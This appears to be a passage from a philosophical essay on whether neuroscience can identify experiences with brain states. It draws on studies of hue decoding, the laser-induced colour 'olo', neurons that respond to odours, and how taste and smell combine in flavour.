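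Timing doesn't pick out the right activity either. Hermann, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal dynamics of the neural representation of hue and luminance polarity*, measured the faint magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head, which change within thousandths of a second. Eighteen people saw coloured spirals for about a tenth of a second each. There were four hues, each in a light and a dark version, and every participant saw each of the eight colours 500 times. A separate decoder for each participant had to choose between two possibilities:

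| | Better than chance from | Most accurate at |
|---|---|---|
| Light or dark version of a hue | 65 ms | 104 ms |
| One hue or another | 80 ms | 122 ms |

Decoders trained to distinguish hues in light spirals could also tell them apart in dark ones, so part of the brain's response to a hue doesn't depend on its lightness. These correlations within individuals are precise, but they don't show that people begin to see the hue after 80 or 122 milliseconds. Information about the hue reaches the eye with the light, passes through several areas and remains decodable for some time. Dennett said of his rewired coffee taster that no physiological fact shows where the taste occurs between tongue and speech. Similarly, decoding a hue at many stages of processing doesn't show at which stage the person sees it.

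### Olo

The strongest example of control is *olo*, the colour that no ordinary light can produce. The eye has three kinds of cone, known as L, M and S because they respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths. The range of the M cones lies between the other two and overlaps completely with them, so any light that excites M cones also excites some of their neighbours. In ordinary vision, the brain never receives a signal from M cones alone. Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, tried to send it one:

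1. They mapped between 1,000 and 2,000 cones in a small patch of each participant's retina and worked out the type of each cone.
2. They tracked the tiny movements that an eye makes even when it tries to keep still.
3. They aimed a laser at selected cones, delivering about 100,000 tiny doses of light per second and correcting for the eye's movements.

The participant saw a small coloured square, roughly as wide as a little finger at arm's length, slightly to one side of the point they were looking at. Fong and colleagues could make a laser that normally looks green appear orange, yellow, green or blue-green by changing which cones received the light. The wavelength stayed the same, so the colour must have depended on the pattern of activity across the cones.

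Their aim was far from perfect. They estimate that only a third of the light that cones absorbed went into the intended cone, and that the neighbours absorbed the rest. A simplified version of their model shows how much this matters. One participant had L, M and S cones in the proportions 60:32:8, so consider 100 cones in that eye, and aim 3 units of light at each of the 32 M cones. One unit hits its target and 2 leak, which makes 64 leaked units in all. If they spread evenly over the 100 cones, each cone receives an extra 0.64. Suppose also that L and M cones are equally sensitive to the laser and that S cones ignore it:

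> Each M cone: 1 + 0.64 = 1.64
>
> Each L cone: 0.64
>
> Share of the signal from M cones: 1.64 ÷ (1.64 + 0.64) ≈ 72%

Perfect aim would give 100%, and an ordinary beam of the same light would give 50%. The participants therefore saw a diluted olo, but it was still beyond the colours of normal vision.

To show this, Fong and colleagues had five people make 222 colour matches, covering olo, other colours and control conditions. The laser square alternated with an adjustable square in the same place, and the participant turned dials until the two looked alike. The most saturated colours that ordinary light can produce come from light of a single wavelength. When the participants tried to match olo with nearly pure teal light of this kind, all of them found olo too saturated and had to add white to it. In effect, they had found that:

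> olo + white = teal
>
> olo = teal − white

No lamp can emit a negative amount of white, so olo lies outside the natural range.

Three of the five participants were co-authors of the paper and knew the study's purpose, but participants didn't know which condition they were seeing, which limited the room for wishful thinking. In some trials, the researchers deliberately aimed each dose of light two cones away from its target. Olo then disappeared, and the square took on the laser's natural colour. In another test, participants had to say which of four ways a red line was pointing on an olo background. They could do this reliably when the laser hit the right cones and could only guess when it didn't.

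The theory behind the experiment predicted some of these results but not others:

| Result | Did the theory predict it? |
|---|---|
| A single laser can produce a range of colours | Yes |
| Olo lies outside the natural range | Yes, if the aim was good enough |
| Misdirected light brings back the laser's own colour | Yes |
| How far outside the range olo lies | Only after the researchers had estimated the leak from the matches |
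| Olo looks blue-green and extremely saturated | No, participants reported this |

The participants called olo "teal", "green" or "blue-greenish". They always rated its saturation 4 out of 4, while the pure lights of matching hue averaged 2.9. Someone who knew the theory might well have guessed most of this in advance, but only if they also knew how teal looks. The nearest natural colours to olo are teals, so they would probably guess a more saturated teal, just as Hume's man might fill in a missing shade of blue. Even then the guess is a little risky, because a colour's hue can shift as it becomes more saturated. So Fong and colleagues warn that the wavelength that best matched diluted olo may not show the exact hue of undiluted olo.

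Olo is thus a clear success for control, including in the two participants who belonged to one of the labs involved but didn't know the study's purpose. It isn't a case of deduction. A structuralist can reasonably say that the theory placed olo beyond teal before anyone had seen it, and that a quality's place is all there is to predict. But a person blind from birth could make the same calculation, and few would say they knew how olo looks.

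The researchers intervened in the eye, and nobody thinks that the look of olo *is* the firing of M cones. Fong and colleagues note that if they hold the activity of every cone steady, the colour fades from view in less than ten seconds. So researchers can control an experience precisely by acting on one of its causes, without having found the state that the experience might be identical with.

### From a peach to the cortex

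An equivalent of olo for flavour would be hard to make, because the nose has several hundred kinds of receptor, while the eye has only three kinds of cone. Scientists know roughly what happens when someone bites into a peach. Its sugars and acids act on cells in the tongue, whose signals reach the *insula*, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. The lactones and esters go up the back of the throat to the nose. Nerve cells there with the same kind of receptor send their fibres to the same spots in the olfactory bulb, so the bulb contains a map of which receptors the peach has set off.

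The bulb then passes signals to several regions, including the *piriform cortex*, the main area for smell, and the *amygdala*, which is involved in emotion. Neurons for similar smells don't seem to lie together in the piriform cortex, so the bulb's map is lost there, and the region has no equivalent of the rings of hues in V4.

The most detailed human recordings come from people with epilepsy, whose doctors had placed electrodes in their brains to find the source of their seizures. Kehl, Mackay and colleagues (2024), in *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain*, recorded 2,416 neurons in 17 such patients as they sniffed 15 smells, including orange, banana and fish. The patients first said whether they liked each smell and later chose its name from four options, which they got right 74% of the time. In four regions, a decoder could identify the smell from 200 neurons more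 often than the chance rate of about 6%:

| Region | Neurons whose activity depended on the smell | Time needed for decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Piriform cortex | 40% | 0.35 seconds |
| Amygdala | 20% | 0.4 seconds |
| Entorhinal cortex | 14% | 0.85 seconds |
| Hippocampus | 12% | 1.1 seconds |

The regions seem to deal with different aspects of a smell. Neurons in the amygdala responded more strongly to smells that the patient liked. The piriform cortex and the hippocampus differed when patients chose the wrong name for a smell. Kehl and colleagues tested whether neurons in each region better predicted the actual smell or the chosen name, repeating the analysis 1,000 times with different sets of neurons. Piriform neurons were better at predicting the actual smell in 76% of the runs, and hippocampal neurons were better at predicting the chosen name in 69%. The commentary *Human olfaction* explains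 that when a patient mislabeled a smell, the activity of hippocampal neurons matched the wrong label.

Kehl and colleagues describe the hippocampal activity as reflecting subjective perception, but the activity may instead have reflected the patient's judgment about the smell. A patient who sniffs an orange and picks "lemon" may have smelled it exactly as usual and chosen the wrong word, as speakers of European languages often do with smells. The finding therefore doesn't establish that the piriform cortex registers the chemical and the hippocampus contains the experience.

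Some neurons responded to more than smells. One in the amygdala fired at the smell of banana, a picture of a banana and the written word. One in the piriform cortex did the same for liquorice, and also responded to the smell of anise, which is used to flavour liquorice sweets. A decoder trained to recognise smells from amygdala neurons could also recognise the matching pictures. If a decoder like this gave the output "peach", the person might be tasting a peach or only reading the word.

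For flavour as a whole, the best evidence on how taste and smell combine comes from Khorisantono, Veldhuizen and Seubert (2025), in *Tastes and retronasal odours evoke a shared flavour-specific neural code*. They first gave 25 people two complete flavours, one sweet and one savoury. Later, in an fMRI scanner, the participants received the tastes without the aromas and the aromas without the tastes, all as liquids in the mouth. The decoders had to say whether a pattern of activity in the insula was sweet or savoury, so guessing would have been right half the time:

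| What the decoder learned from | What it had to identify | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes | Tastes | 57% |
| Aromas | Aromas | 57% |
| One of the two | The other | 54% |

The smallest figure, 54%, is the most important because it means that a sweet-smelling aroma produces activity in the insula slightly like that produced by sugar. In the front part of the insula, where most of the overlap lay, the figure was 58%. This may help to explain why strawberry aroma seems to taste sweet, and why people eating a peach find it so hard to separate taste from smell. The results didn't depend on how much more the participants liked one flavour than the other.

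A decoder can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the experience being studied. Khorisantono and colleagues searched the rest of the brain and found the most accurate decoding between tastes and aromas in a region towards the back that isn't usually much involved in flavour. They had paired each flavour with an abstract picture, and they suspect that the activity there reflected the pictures.

Each of these decoders was trained and tested on the same person's brain, so the findings are correlations. The flavours were also ones that nobody would confuse. Telling sweet from savoury 57% of the time falls far short of telling a ripe peach from an unripe one, which differ in the balance of their sugars and in a few dozen aroma compounds. *Multiscale Coupling From Mastication to Retronasal Aroma Perception* comes closer because it compares versions of one food grilled for different lengths of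 time, and ripening also changes a single food by degrees. Electrodes on the scalp picked up stronger responses to the aroma, especially towards the front of the brain, as the grilling time increased. But a stronger response might mean only that the aroma was stronger, and a ripe peach differs from an unripe one in more than the strength of its flavour. A fair test would match ripe and unripe samples for intensity and pleasantness, then check whether a decoder could still tell them apart.

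Another approach uses computer models to predict a smell from the structure of a molecule. Researchers train the models on thousands of molecules that people have described with words such as "fruity" or "grassy", then test them on new ones. Such a model could predict that people will call an unfamiliar lactone peachy. But it predicts words directly from molecules, without any data about the brain, so it can't be used to identify which brain state the smell goes with. It also depends on people having smelled and described the training molecules, since the structure of a lactone doesn't reveal what "peachy" smells like.

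### What a perfect match would leave open

A camera pointed at Bannert and Bartels' rings could have identified their colours better than any brain scan. A decoder's accuracy therefore measures how much information a signal carries about the stimulus. To learn about the experience, researchers need cases where the stimulus or the experience changes without the other. When a steady colour fades from view, for example, some brain activity presumably continues unchanged and some fades with the colour. Only the activity that fades is a good candidate for the experience. The hypnosis studies of pain similarly changed how a pain felt while the hot water stayed the same.

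Suppose this research succeeds completely. Neuroscientists find a brain state, X, that occurs whenever anyone tastes a ripe peach, whether eating one or dreaming about it, and never otherwise. They can predict the taste in people they have never scanned and produce it by producing X. Would they have shown that the taste *is* X?

They would have excluded many alternatives. We know that the firing of M cones only helps to cause the look of olo, because the firing can continue after the colour fades. By hypothesis, X never continues without the taste. A physicalist would take this as an excellent reason to identify the taste with X, and would accept the identity even if nothing further explained it. A dualist would say that X causes the taste according to a law, and no further scan or intervention could show which of them was right.

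Long before that point, experiments can show that a proposed identity is *false*. Khorisantono and colleagues also found that the patterns of activity for tastes in the insula drifted over time, as they do in rats and mice, but participants identified the flavours about equally well in each session. If the taste of sugar were one exact pattern in the insula, the taste should have changed as the pattern drifted. Perhaps the taste did change, but too slightly for anyone to notice. If it didn't, it must be something that stays the same while the pattern changes, such as activity in another area, the difference between the patterns for sweet and savoury, or the effects of the patterns. A physicalist who chose the last option would have moved from a mechanistic description of the taste to a functional one.
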